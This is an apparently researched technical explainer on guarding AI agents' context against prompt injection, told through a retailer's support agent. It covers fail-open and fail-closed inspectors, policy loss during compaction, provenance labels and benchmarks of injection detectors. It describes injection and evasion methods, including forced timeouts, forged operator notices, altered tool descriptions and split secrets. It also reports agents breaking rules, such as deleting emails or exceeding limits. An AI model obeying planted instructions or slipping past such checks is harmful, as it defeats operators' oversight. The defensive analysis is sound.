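An inspector can crash, time out or lose its network connection. The agent then stops if the inspector fails closed, or continues with an uninspected context if it fails open. The `FAILURE_VERDICT` setting in the pseudocode determines which happens.

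Vendors differ on what should happen when a check fails. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review of a sensitive tool call times out or becomes unavailable. Arcjet, which sells security tools for developers, states in *How do I screen inbound prompts in OpenAI Agents SDK?* that its direct check fails open. LangChain tells developers not to let middleware errors crash the agent, which is sensible for a logging function but dangerous for an inspector if the developer responds by ignoring the error. OpenAI's separate guardrails library has a setting that raises an error when a guardrail fails to run properly. Developers have to look for that setting, because without it a guardrail that never ran can look the same as one that found nothing wrong.

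Whether the inspector fails open or closed matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents make more model calls. Suppose the inspector fails at random on one check in 1,000. A ticket with 50 checks then has a 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, chance of at least one failure. If the inspector fails closed, roughly one ticket in 20 stops unnecessarily. Retrying each failed check once would cut that to about one in 20,000 if the failures were independent, but during an outage both attempts fail.

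If the inspector fails open, the same 4.9% of tickets include an uninspected call. An inspector that rereads the whole context at each check may find the planted instruction one step late, while one that checks each new piece only once would never return to the piece it missed. Even with the full reread, the model has already had one chance to act on the instruction, and a card number in the uninspected call would already be with the provider.

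An attacker can deliberately cause a timeout by sending the agent more text than the inspector can read within its time limit. A check that fails open then lets that text through, while one that fails closed lets the attacker halt the retailer's customer service. NIST recommends running enforcement components in several places to reduce the risk of a halt, but acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate it.

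Older design guidance favours failing closed, because people soon complain when they are wrongly denied access but may not notice when access is wrongly granted. Many agents could instead run with fewer capabilities while the inspector is down. For example, the harness could let a support agent keep answering questions about delivery times with its refund and email tools switched off. This limits what a planted instruction can do, but the uninspected context still goes to the provider, so a strict rule about customer data would still have to fail closed.

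### An attacker cannot alter the check

A hook runs in the same program as the agent, or beside it on the same machine. This may be safe enough for the support agent, whose tools only look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. A coding agent, however, can usually edit files and run commands. Pi, for example, loads extensions from certain folders. If the agent can write to them, an injected instruction could lead it to change the inspection code. This is a realistic concern because the agents in Li and colleagues' experiments often copied planted text into files with more authority. The operator should put the hook's code and settings where the agent can't write, and start the harness from an account that the agent's tools can't use.

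The inspector also has to read hostile text. A program that searches for card numbers will not follow instructions in that text, but an inspector built on a language model might.

A gateway runs on a separate machine, out of reach of the agent's tools, but anyone who breaks into it gains far more. It holds the whole organisation's keys to the provider and reads every context in plain text. It can also change contexts, since it has to redact them. An intruder could remove the refund rule from every support ticket, or add a sentence to the system message. The provider would accept the result as coming from the retailer, and the harness would not detect the change.

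NIST similarly warns that an administrator with access to the rules for access decisions can change them without approval or by mistake, and that a compromised component that makes these decisions can grant access the policy forbids. It recommends monitoring such components, logging every change to their configuration and making the changes subject to audit. It also warns that an attacker may trick software agents that help administer security into acting on the attacker's behalf. An agent whose contexts pass through the gateway should therefore have no permission to change the gateway's policy.

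According to NIST, monitoring data stored for later analysis also becomes a target for attackers and should have the most restrictive access rules. If the gateway logs each full context for the support ticket, the 50 records total 5.9 million tokens, though the final context has only 216,000. Most of the records include the card number. The tool that holds the policies needs the same restrictive access rules, because it can show an attacker which accounts are worth taking over.

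The developer's debugging records can expose data that a filter has redacted. Traces in OpenAI's SDK record the steps of a run and can include the inputs and outputs of tools and model calls. A filter may hide the card number from the model while the trace of the order lookup still contains it. OpenAI provides a setting that omits these inputs and outputs while keeping a record of which steps took place.

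After a wrong refund, investigators will want to know which document led to it, and they can't learn that from a log of verdicts alone. One compromise is to store each new piece of context once, after redaction, with its provenance label and verdict, and to record each full context as a list of fingerprints. An authorised investigator can then rebuild the 50th context from the pieces, while the retailer keeps about one twenty-seventh of the text. The retailer can also delete a customer's order record without searching every later copy of it. NIST adds that organisations should assess the privacy risks of intercepting and logging traffic, which may mean informing users or asking for their consent.

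### Choosing where to put the check

Only the model provider can read the complete context, including the stored conversation, the decrypted items and its own system message, but it is poorly placed to enforce the retailer's rules. The provider doesn't know that refunds above $200 need approval unless the retailer can configure such a rule, and the retailer can't verify that the check ran. A check at the provider also comes too late to enforce a rule about what data may leave the company. Protections in one of a provider's products may be missing from another. For example, OpenAI notes that applications built with its Agents SDK don't get Codex's automatic review of risky actions by default.

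| Condition | Hook in the harness | Gateway | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call passes through | Only for agents and runs that use the hook | For all calls, if no other route is open | For all calls to that provider |
| Reads what the model reads | Most of it, but other code may edit the request afterwards | The request as it leaves, without what the provider stores, encrypts or adds | Everything |
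| Can stop or change the call | Yes, if the call waits for the verdict | Yes | Yes, but the provider already has the data |
| Attacker cannot alter it | Hard to ensure if the agent can edit files or run commands | Easier, but one intrusion affects every agent | Out of the agent's reach, and out of the customer's control |

A hook has an advantage that the conditions don't capture, because the harness has information on which tool returned each piece of text, which file it was in and which customer it concerns. A gateway receives messages with roles, and a role often doesn't match the text's actual source. Any rule that depends on provenance labels therefore needs either a hook or a harness that sends the labels with the request.

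An operator could combine the hook and the gateway. The hook inspects the context, with its labels, and attaches a signed fingerprint of the version it approved. The gateway computes the fingerprint of the request it receives and rejects the call if the fingerprints differ or the signature is missing. Requests that skipped the hook, or that other code edited after inspection, would then not reach the provider. The signing key would have to be stored where the agent's tools can't read it, and the gateway still couldn't check text that the provider adds on its own servers.

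## Which rules about the context can be checked exactly?

Ordinary code can check some rules exactly by comparing the assembled context with something the operator already holds, such as an approved text, a list or the harness's own log. The same context then always gets the same result, and wording that would persuade a model has no effect on the code. The result covers only what the code compares. For example, code can establish that a refund rule appears word for word in the context, but not that the model will follow it.

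### Required policy text

The operator stores each required rule outside the conversation, together with its fingerprint. Before every call, code looks for the rule in the context and compares its fingerprint with the stored one. If the rule is missing or a single character differs, the code inserts the stored version or stops the call.

Compaction, in which an agent summarises its own history to free up context, is the main reason to run this check. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents tasks long enough to force compaction. One benchmark asks the agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch and sets three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions between programmers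 and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Compaction frequency had little effect on the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so an operator who checks only whether the agent finishes its tasks may not notice the loss.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users' instructions, such as a ban on deleting emails before the user confirms, survive when they are inserted into long histories that several programs then compact. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the test.

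### Policy-carriage integrity

Santos-Grueiro gives the name "policy-carriage integrity" to a broader requirement: every trusted policy that could apply must be present, sound and correctly bound in the context just before the model acts. A policy is sound if its wording permits nothing that the original forbids, and correctly bound if it still applies to the same person, object and condition. He describes three ways to fail, which could affect the retailer's refund rule as follows:

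- **Eviction:** the harness drops the rule to make room for newer messages.
- **Semantic weakening:** a summary turns the rule into "check large refunds with a colleague where appropriate", which leaves room for a $450 refund without approval.
- **Misbinding:** the context contains the sentence "an employee has approved the refund for this order", but the customer has since asked about a second order, and the model takes "this order" to mean that one.

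Comparing fingerprints catches eviction and weakening but not misbinding, which leaves the words unchanged. To prevent misbinding, the harness can write the order number into the approval, so that code can compare it with the order number in the proposed refund. Santos-Grueiro's experiments gave the least evidence for misbinding. When a summary makes a rule stricter, he counts that as a loss of usefulness, not a security failure.

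To run the check, the code needs to know which policies could apply, but the model has not yet chosen an action. Santos-Grueiro's answer is to collect the policies for every action the model could choose:

A⁺(P, X, q) = ⋃ ApplicablePolicies(P, X, α), taken over every action α in C(X, q)

P is the operator's register of trusted policies, X is the set of facts the harness has verified (such as which customer has logged in), q is the request, and C(X, q) is the set of actions available for that request. If the support agent has a refund tool, the set of policies for those actions includes the refund rule even when the customer only wants a delivery date. This set is larger than necessary, but it can't leave out a relevant policy if the register is complete. Once the model proposes a tool call, an action check can determine exactly which policies apply.

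### Replaying recorded agents with less space

Santos-Grueiro tested what happens to a policy when software shortens the history around it. He replayed recordings from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents (1,672 model calls in 90 customer-service tasks), and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent (324 steps in five coding sessions). He placed the policy either in a protected system position or in an ordinary early message, and varied the "pressure", which is the number of tokens of ordinary material divided by the space available for it.

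| Position of the policy | How the software shortens history | Policy kept at pressure 0.5 | At pressure 1 | At pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected system position | AutoGen with a token limit, OpenHands with rolling removal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary message | AutoGen, message buffer | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Ordinary message | AutoGen, token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary message | AutoGen, keeping the beginning and end | 43% | 15% | 0% |
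| Ordinary message | OpenHands, rolling removal | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary message | OpenHands, summaries | 100% | 0% | 0% |

OpenHands' summaries weakened the policy but did not remove it. Two other settings never shortened anything, so they kept the policy at every level but exceeded the space limit.

The original recordings never came close to overflowing, with a highest pressure of 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands. The replay therefore shows what the software does when space runs out, but not how often that happens in practice. Longer tasks do reach the limit. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the GPT models compacted their history 15 to 28 times per run, although the researchers had chosen the limit of 160,000 tokens.

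### The preflight check

Keeping policies in a protected position fails if they don't fit in the available space. Santos-Grueiro constructed 48 cases to test this. In one design, the harness copied the exact text of every applicable policy into the context, as far as space allowed. In 25 of the 48 cases, it called the model with some policies missing and gave no warning. With extra space, this still happened in 20 cases.

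He then added a preflight check in code that counts the tokens in the complete set of policies before assembling the context and stops the run if they don't fit. Silent continuations fell from 25 to 0, and those 25 cases now failed closed, so the operator would have to divide the task, find more space or hand it to a person. When the harness tried to include every policy in the register, applicable or not, the check stopped all 48 cases. An operator with hundreds of policies therefore needs a reliable way to select the applicable ones, while a retailer whose refund rule takes a few dozen tokens will seldom run out of space.

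Santos-Grueiro also describes a fuller design, ControlCapsule, which adds stable identifiers, records of where each policy came from and a check on the model's proposed actions. In the same test, its compact version failed closed in 27 cases, two of them only because its own formatting took up space. He reports no measured advantage over copying the exact text and running a preflight check. The fuller design's manifest for each call would help any operator by listing which policies should have been present, which were present, their fingerprints and whether the harness stopped. After a wrong refund, an investigator could use the manifest to see whether the model had the rule.

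### Whether a missing rule changes behaviour

Santos-Grueiro also ran 90 tests with five models to see whether losing a policy led to unsafe actions, and no model proposed one. However, the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of the tests, so the true rate of unsafe actions in such cases could still be as high as about 14%. In every test, the tool descriptions also contained indirect hints about the policy, and the final request never asked for anything forbidden. In a separate, smaller comparison with neutral requests, agents handling documents disclosed a secret in 4 of 24 runs without the policy and in none of 24 runs with it.

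Chen (2026) found larger effects in *Governance Decay*, which tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule and a later request that would break it. For example, a rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company, and the user would then ask the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. No model broke the rule while it was in the full context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

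The two studies differ mainly in the last request, which asked directly for the forbidden action in Chen's study and was neutral in Santos-Grueiro's. A customer who asks for a $450 refund is closer to Chen's case, because the obvious way to help is to break the rule. After compaction, violations of Chen's $100 spending limit rose by 43 percentage points. Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 points on average. They rose by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not destroying a production database, which models often follow without being told to.

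Chen's experiments also support storing important rules in the system message, which many frameworks don't compact. Violations didn't increase when the rule was there, but rose by 50 points when it was a user's standing instruction and 45 points when it was a memory. The remedy for rules stored elsewhere is to copy each one back word for word after every compaction and check that it is there. This brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Agents with the restored rule still completed 99% of the permitted actions that Chen tested.

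An agent can break a rule even when its exact text is in the context. Wang and colleagues had an agent suggest emails to delete, with an instruction to wait for approval. In 100 sessions, no agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. When the instruction was repeated after compaction, 13 still did. Those sessions used a single open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Chen broke the stronger defence by adding a forged notice to recent messages that the operator had replaced the restored rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced them only to 10%. The fingerprint check would have passed every time, because the real rule was present and unaltered.

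### Tool definitions, roles and history

Fingerprints also work for tool definitions. An outside company that supplies a tool may change its description after the retailer has approved it, and the model will treat the new description as guidance on when and how to use the tool. Under hash pinning, an employee reviews the definition once and stores its fingerprint (a hash), and code compares that with the current definition's fingerprint before every call. The code should put the definition's fields in a fixed order before hashing, so that reordering alone doesn't raise an alarm.

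Santos-Grueiro found altered tool descriptions in 113 of the 1,000 recorded runs in ATBench, a public collection of agent runs. In 65 of those 113, the agent called a tool whose description had been altered. The runs are not a sample of ordinary use, so they don't show how often this happens to companies. Pinning also requires ongoing work, because someone must review each genuine update before the agent can use the tool again. The supplier can also change the program behind a description without changing the description itself, and the fingerprint will still match.

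A rule about message roles needs a list of the roles each source may use. At the retailer, a seller's product page may enter only as a tool result, the customer's text only as a user message, and the refund rule only as a system or developer message. The harness records each text's source when it arrives, and code compares the message's role with the list. The rule follows Santos-Grueiro's principle that a text's authority should come from its recorded origin, never from its wording. A web page worded as a system policy should therefore get only the authority of a web page. Many harnesses would fail this check today, since Li and colleagues found that most sources they confirmed entered in the system role.

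The history check compares the context with a log that the harness writes as the conversation happens. Both should contain the same messages, in the same order and with the same fingerprints. This catches an assistant message that the model never produced, or an old order record that another program has edited. Compaction complicates the check because it replaces many messages with a summary. If the log records which messages each summary replaced, code can confirm that the compaction step produced the summary, but not that the summary is accurate.

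The messages in which Parloa's testers typed fake agent replies would pass this check, because the caller did type those replies. But the harness's log also shows whether the tool that verifies a caller's identity has returned a success, so code can keep account details out of the context until that happens, whatever the caller claims.

### Secrets and other customers' records

Many secrets have a recognisable format. Payment card numbers end in a check digit computed from the other digits, so code can reject most numbers that only look like cards. About one random number in ten still passes, which could cause false alarms in a shop that uses long order numbers. The retailer can find its own passwords and access keys by searching the context for their exact values, without relying on format.

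Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free program from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, that screens everything an agent writes to or reads from its memory. The program compares fingerprints to check that fixed values haven't changed, protects certain entries against modification, and looks for known formats for secrets, signs of prompt injection and unusual sizes. Depending on the operator's policy, it then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the text.

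In its benchmark, the program caught 37 of the 40 attacks and flagged none of the 15 harmless samples, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. It missed a GitHub token with 37 characters after its prefix because the pattern expected 36, and a Google key with 38 because the pattern expected 35. It also missed a 58,913-byte block of data, which was just under the program's limit of 64 kilobytes. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, said that the patterns have fixed lengths to avoid flagging random strings, and that they go out of date when providers change their formats.

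The benchmark is too small to measure false alarms well. A program that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless items would still flag none of 15 about three times out of four. The benchmark's attacks also weren't adapted to the published rules. Someone who has read the patterns can evade them by encoding a secret or splitting it into pieces, but neither trick works against the fingerprints or the protected entries. A pattern search is therefore good at catching secrets included by accident, such as the card number in the retailer's order record, but much weaker against someone trying to hide one.

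Other customers' records are easier to find in the context if they are structured, because code can compare the customer number in each order record with the number on the ticket. This comparison doesn't work on free text. If a delivery firm's email describes three customers' parcels in ordinary sentences, no field identifies the customer each sentence is about. The harness could still label the whole email with a list of the people allowed to see it.

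### Provenance labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft research system that calculates with provenance labels. It uses two kinds:

- An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted.
- A confidentiality label lists who may read the text.

When the harness puts several pieces into one context, the context takes the combination of their labels, which the researchers write with the symbol ⊔:

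label(context) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

For integrity, one untrusted piece makes the whole context untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every piece may read the whole context. Suppose two customers of a retailer, Ana and Ben, may each read only their own order, while the retailer's staff may read both. If both orders are in the context, only the staff may read text that the model produces from it, so the harness must refuse to send that text to Ana.

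The label then limits what the agent may do next. FIDES permits a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if the context that led to it is trusted. It permits a message only if every recipient is among the permitted readers. Here is how the integrity rule could work for the damaged order, if the retailer treats refunds as consequential:

| Call | What the harness adds before the call | Its label | Label of the whole context | Refund allowed? |
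|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool definitions, the customer's message | Trusted | Trusted | Yes |
| 2 | The order record from the retailer's database | Trusted | Trusted | Yes |
| 3 | An email from the delivery firm | Untrusted | Untrusted | No |
| 4 | The retailer's own record of the customer's earlier refunds | Trusted | Untrusted | No |

If the model proposes a refund at the fourth call, the harness will refuse it because of the email at the third, even if the refund is justified and the email contains no injection. A detector that misses 15 injections in 100 would let some of them influence a refund, while the label rule has no such error rate, provided that the harness labels the email correctly.

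The table depends on how the retailer chooses to label the customer's message. FIDES assumes that the user is trusted, which suits an employee with an email assistant, but a retailer's customer is a stranger. If the retailer labelled the customer's message as untrusted, no refund would be possible. The researchers' framework also allows integrity labels that list everyone who could have written part of the text. The retailer could then permit a refund as long as the only possible writers were its own staff and the customer who placed the order. The delivery firm's email would add another possible writer, so it would still block the refund.

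FIDES checks labels just before a tool call because the researchers treat calls to the model as harmless. They note that the check can also come earlier. A company that regards its model provider as an outsider could apply the reader rule before the model call and withhold any context the provider is not permitted to read.

### Labels that spread

Costa and colleagues tested their labels on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated workplaces. An ordinary agent with no label rules fell for 152 attacks. With the rules in force, no attack succeeded. But the rules also stopped a great deal of legitimate work. The following table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with no attack under way, by agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

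| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, label rules | FIDES, label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The security result depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no list of future attacks and has to decide in advance which sources to distrust. Marking too few would let an attack through, and marking too many would block more work.

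Rules based on labels stop so much work because a model mixes everything it reads. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did, and the answer takes the combined label of everything in the context. When the agent saves an untrusted answer to a file or memory, the label goes with it, and later contexts that include that answer become untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking becomes useless. Compaction doesn't help, because a summary has to take the combined label of everything it summarises. An agent that has read one seller's page is still working in an untrusted context at its 50th call.

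Several of the proposed remedies keep untrusted text away from the main model. FIDES can store a tool result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. An agent can then forward the delivery firm's email to an employee without reading it, so the context stays trusted. Averaged across the test workplaces, this remedy and the next let FIDES complete about 8 percentage points more tasks under the label rules than the ordinary agent did. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gain was 16 points. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed fewer travel tasks than the ordinary agent, because many travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and the model made mistakes with the variables.

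When the agent needs to know what the email contains, FIDES can pass the email to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The harness can restrict that model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. For the refund, the question might be "Does the delivery firm confirm that the parcel was damaged?" A yes or no can't contain instructions, so the operator may decide to accept it as a basis for a refund. An attacker who controls the email can still turn a no into a yes, but can't change the amount or the recipient. The researchers did not use fixed forms in their AgentDojo tests, so the results above don't measure how well they work.

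Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions it reads. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required it to open a file and carry out the instructions inside, which the rules exist to prevent. The operator can make explicit exceptions for these cases. Endorsement lets the agent treat particular untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. For example, an employee could endorse the delivery firm's email after reading it. Declassification allows the release of particular confidential data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents could support such decisions, but adds that a signature proves only where a document came from, not that it is safe.

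Researchers are also trying to make the labels more precise. If removing a document from the context doesn't change the model's answer, the answer might not need that document's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes measuring how much information an answer contains about each source, and studying the model's internals. These methods would block less work, but they rely on estimates, so the resulting labels would no longer be exact. An attacker could look for documents whose influence the estimate misses.

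### Tracing influence after the run

Labels can also get lost between sessions. If a harness keeps them only in its working memory, a note that an agent copied from a web page comes back in a later session as an ordinary memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing program that saves the labels next to each stored memory and restores them when the agent retrieves it. Code that runs before a model call could do the same. This would help with the false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted, because a harmless-looking preference would still have the label of the document it came from.

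The rest of NeuroTaint relies on judgement. It compares texts by meaning to find content that the agent has reworded. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same tool call without the suspicious document. This covers cases where a document changes what the agent does but none of its words appear in the call.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written, half of which had outside text influencing a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 (6.5%) and raised false alarms on 16 of the other 200 (8%). Their version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms.

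The comparison is unfavourable to FIDES partly because the benchmark counts a false alarm whenever FIDES refuses a call over untrusted text that turned out to have no effect. FIDES refuses such calls by design: to prevent harm, it treats any untrusted text in the context as a possible influence. The misses are more worrying for anyone relying on labels, because they include influence that crossed from one session to another.

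NeuroTaint examines the record after the agent has finished, taking an average of 0.25 seconds per run. It can help the retailer find out which email led to a wrong refund, but only after the agent has paid it.

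## How well can detectors find planted instructions in a long context?

A label can record that an email came from outside the company, but not whether the email contains an attacker's instructions. To find those instructions before the model reads them, an inspector has to judge the wording, and it will sometimes be wrong. Most benchmarks measure error rates on texts of a few hundred tokens at most, while the retailer's agent reads 216,000 tokens at its 50th call.

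### Small classifiers

The detectors that need the least computing power are classifiers, small language models that produce a score instead of text. Developers train them on examples of harmless and hostile text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers from 2023 to 2026. They have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them small enough for an operator to run one on every tool result.

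A classifier reads only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. For longer text, Meta tells users of Prompt Guard to split it into segments of 512 tokens. The operator can then score each segment and take the highest score. Most other classifiers cut the text off at the limit. If the retailer gave one of those the whole context of the 50th call, the classifier would read only part of the retailer's own instructions and tool definitions, which fill the first 15,000 tokens. The operator therefore has to split the context or check each tool result when it arrives.

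### Models as judges

Liu also tested two judges, general-purpose language models that answer a question about the text, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the answer began with "Yes" relative to "No".

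Liu set the alarm threshold so that the judges flagged 1% of harmless tool outputs. At that threshold, the judges caught 54% to 78% of the injections in two agent benchmarks. A judge can use the user's request to decide what is out of place, but what it catches seems to depend on what its prompt asks. Liu's prompt asked about unrequested actions and tasks. On a third benchmark, one judge caught 69% of one group of attacks hidden in code, but only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question.

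Known-answer detection tests how a model responds to the text instead of asking a model about it. The inspector gives the model a trivial task, such as repeating a secret word, followed by the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it. DataSentinel is a version of this method that uses a model trained specifically for the test.

### Locating the passage first

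A planted instruction of 50 tokens makes up 0.02% of the retailer's last context. Two methods from Pennsylvania State University use attention weights to narrow the search. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the token a model is processing.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe a check with four steps:

1. The agent's model reads its context and proposes an action, such as a tool call.
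2. A second model processes the user's task, the context and the action. Code finds the three stretches of ten tokens with the highest attention weights from the action.
3. The code keeps 150 tokens before each stretch and 50 after it, about 630 tokens in all.
4. A monitor model receives these passages, the task, the action and a list of rules on what counts as an injection. It gives a short explanation and a verdict, and quotes the injected text if it finds any.

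The operator can change the rules. One default rule for agents is that text from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice, is not an injection. Rules that a language model wrote worked about as well as the researchers' own.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 22% to at most 1%, while the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks instead of 73%. On six sets of long documents, it reduced attack success from as high as 89% to at most 6%. But the monitor did nearly as well without the locating step. The largest difference was in a code-completion task, where one kind of attack succeeded 10% of the time without that step and 3% with it. Most of the accuracy at these lengths (4,000 to 20,000 tokens) therefore comes from the monitor and its rules, and it is unclear how much locating would help at 216,000 tokens.

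AgentWatcher checks proposed actions, so it can't keep an injection from reaching the model. Each check takes 8.2 seconds on average, and Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its ordinary tasks. In one false alarm, the user wanted a pencil set, and AgentWatcher flagged an email from a colleague who asked the user to buy a light bulb with the colleague's account. The email was a harmless part of the benchmark, but a careful person might also have flagged it because it asked for a purchase outside the agent's task.

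*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works before the model call and deletes suspicious text instead of raising an alarm. It gives a small model the text, tells it to follow any instructions there, and has it produce a single token. Code then finds the parts of the text with the highest attention weights from that token, groups neighbouring ones, and deletes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. PISanitizer repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections. Attackers face a trade-off, because the better an instruction is at making models obey, the more attention it should attract and the more likely the code is to delete it.

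In tests on the same six sets of long documents, between 27% and 100% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and at most 4% succeeded with PISanitizer. It deleted an average of 0.81 tokens from harmless texts. In texts with an injection, it removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it deleted were injected. It took about 1.8 seconds per text.

PISanitizer is designed to clean text that is pure data, but an assembled context also contains many instructions that the model should follow. Running it on the retailer's whole context would probably delete the refund rule. Even if it ran only on the parts that the harness has labelled as outside data, it might remove something the agent needs, such as a delivery firm's request that the customer keep the damaged packaging.

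### Error rates on long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark built from documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. For each task, the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 documents and collected real ones, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker wants a specific result, such as a high score for the paper or approval of the code. In the detector tests, the planted text claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the conference's organisers.

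The table gives each detector's lowest and highest error rates across the four jobs, on the documents that GPT-5 wrote.

| Detector | Method | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Looks for a shift in a model's attention away from its task | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test, specially trained model | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| KAD | Known-answer test | 100% | 0% |
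| DistilBERT | Small classifier | 100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa (Protect AI) | Small classifier | 0% | 100% |
| EVD | Uses a numerical representation of the text | 0% | 100% |
| PIShield | Uses a model's internal state | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Small classifier | 41–95% | 0–5% |

Four of the nine detectors gave every document the same verdict, so they couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless documents. PIShield never flagged a harmless document, but it missed 85% of the attacks in email threads, which are the closest of the four kinds of document to the retailer's tool results. On email threads, every detector either flagged at least 43% of the harmless ones or missed at least 85% of the attacks. Results on the real documents followed the same pattern. In PISanitizer's tests on other long texts, Geng and colleagues also found that DataSentinel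 and Attention Tracker flagged everything, while Prompt Guard missed 50% to 99% of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested splitting a document into segments, which makes the planted text a larger share of what the detector reads at one time. They treated a document as hostile if the detector flagged any segment. No detector reached a good balance between misses and false alarms at any segment size. Smaller segments reduced misses but greatly increased false alarms, since each extra segment is another chance to flag something harmless. Larger segments had the opposite effect.

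Another experiment measured the effect of length by itself, though on defences that protect the model and not on detectors alone. The injection was surrounded by a paper's abstract, its abstract and two sections, or its full text, while the paper, attack and model stayed the same. PromptLocate, which uses DataSentinel to detect an injection and then cuts out the passage, let 13% of attacks succeed with the abstract and 45% with the full paper. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ignore planted instructions, the figure rose from 0% to 78%. The extra text may have weakened the signal that the defence relies on or changed the injection's position relative to the trusted instructions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

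LongPIBench gives the model one document in one call, so it doesn't test agents. Most of its tests of defences used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. This matters more for the attack success rates than for the detectors' error rates, which depend mostly on the detector and the document. The attack wasn't limited to small models, as it succeeded in 61% of cases with GPT-5.6, averaged over the four jobs.

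### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

Liu's October 2026 study is closer to an agent's work. It uses the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Liu then planted injections, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it had changed. In τ-bench, Liu put the injections in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

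The study also used BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code answers. The table shows results for six of the 15 detectors. In the middle column, a task counts as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless outputs at the default threshold. The last three columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo / τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
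|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% / 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% / 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. An operator who chose it for its BIPIA score would have a detector that misses nearly all injections at that threshold and stops most harmless tasks at its default setting. It flagged a bank's message that a password had been updated, giving it the highest possible score.

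Across the 15 detectors, detection rank on one benchmark was a weak predictor of rank on another. False alarms were more consistent, in that detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too. However, false-alarm rates on web pages and emails did not predict the rates on either benchmark well.

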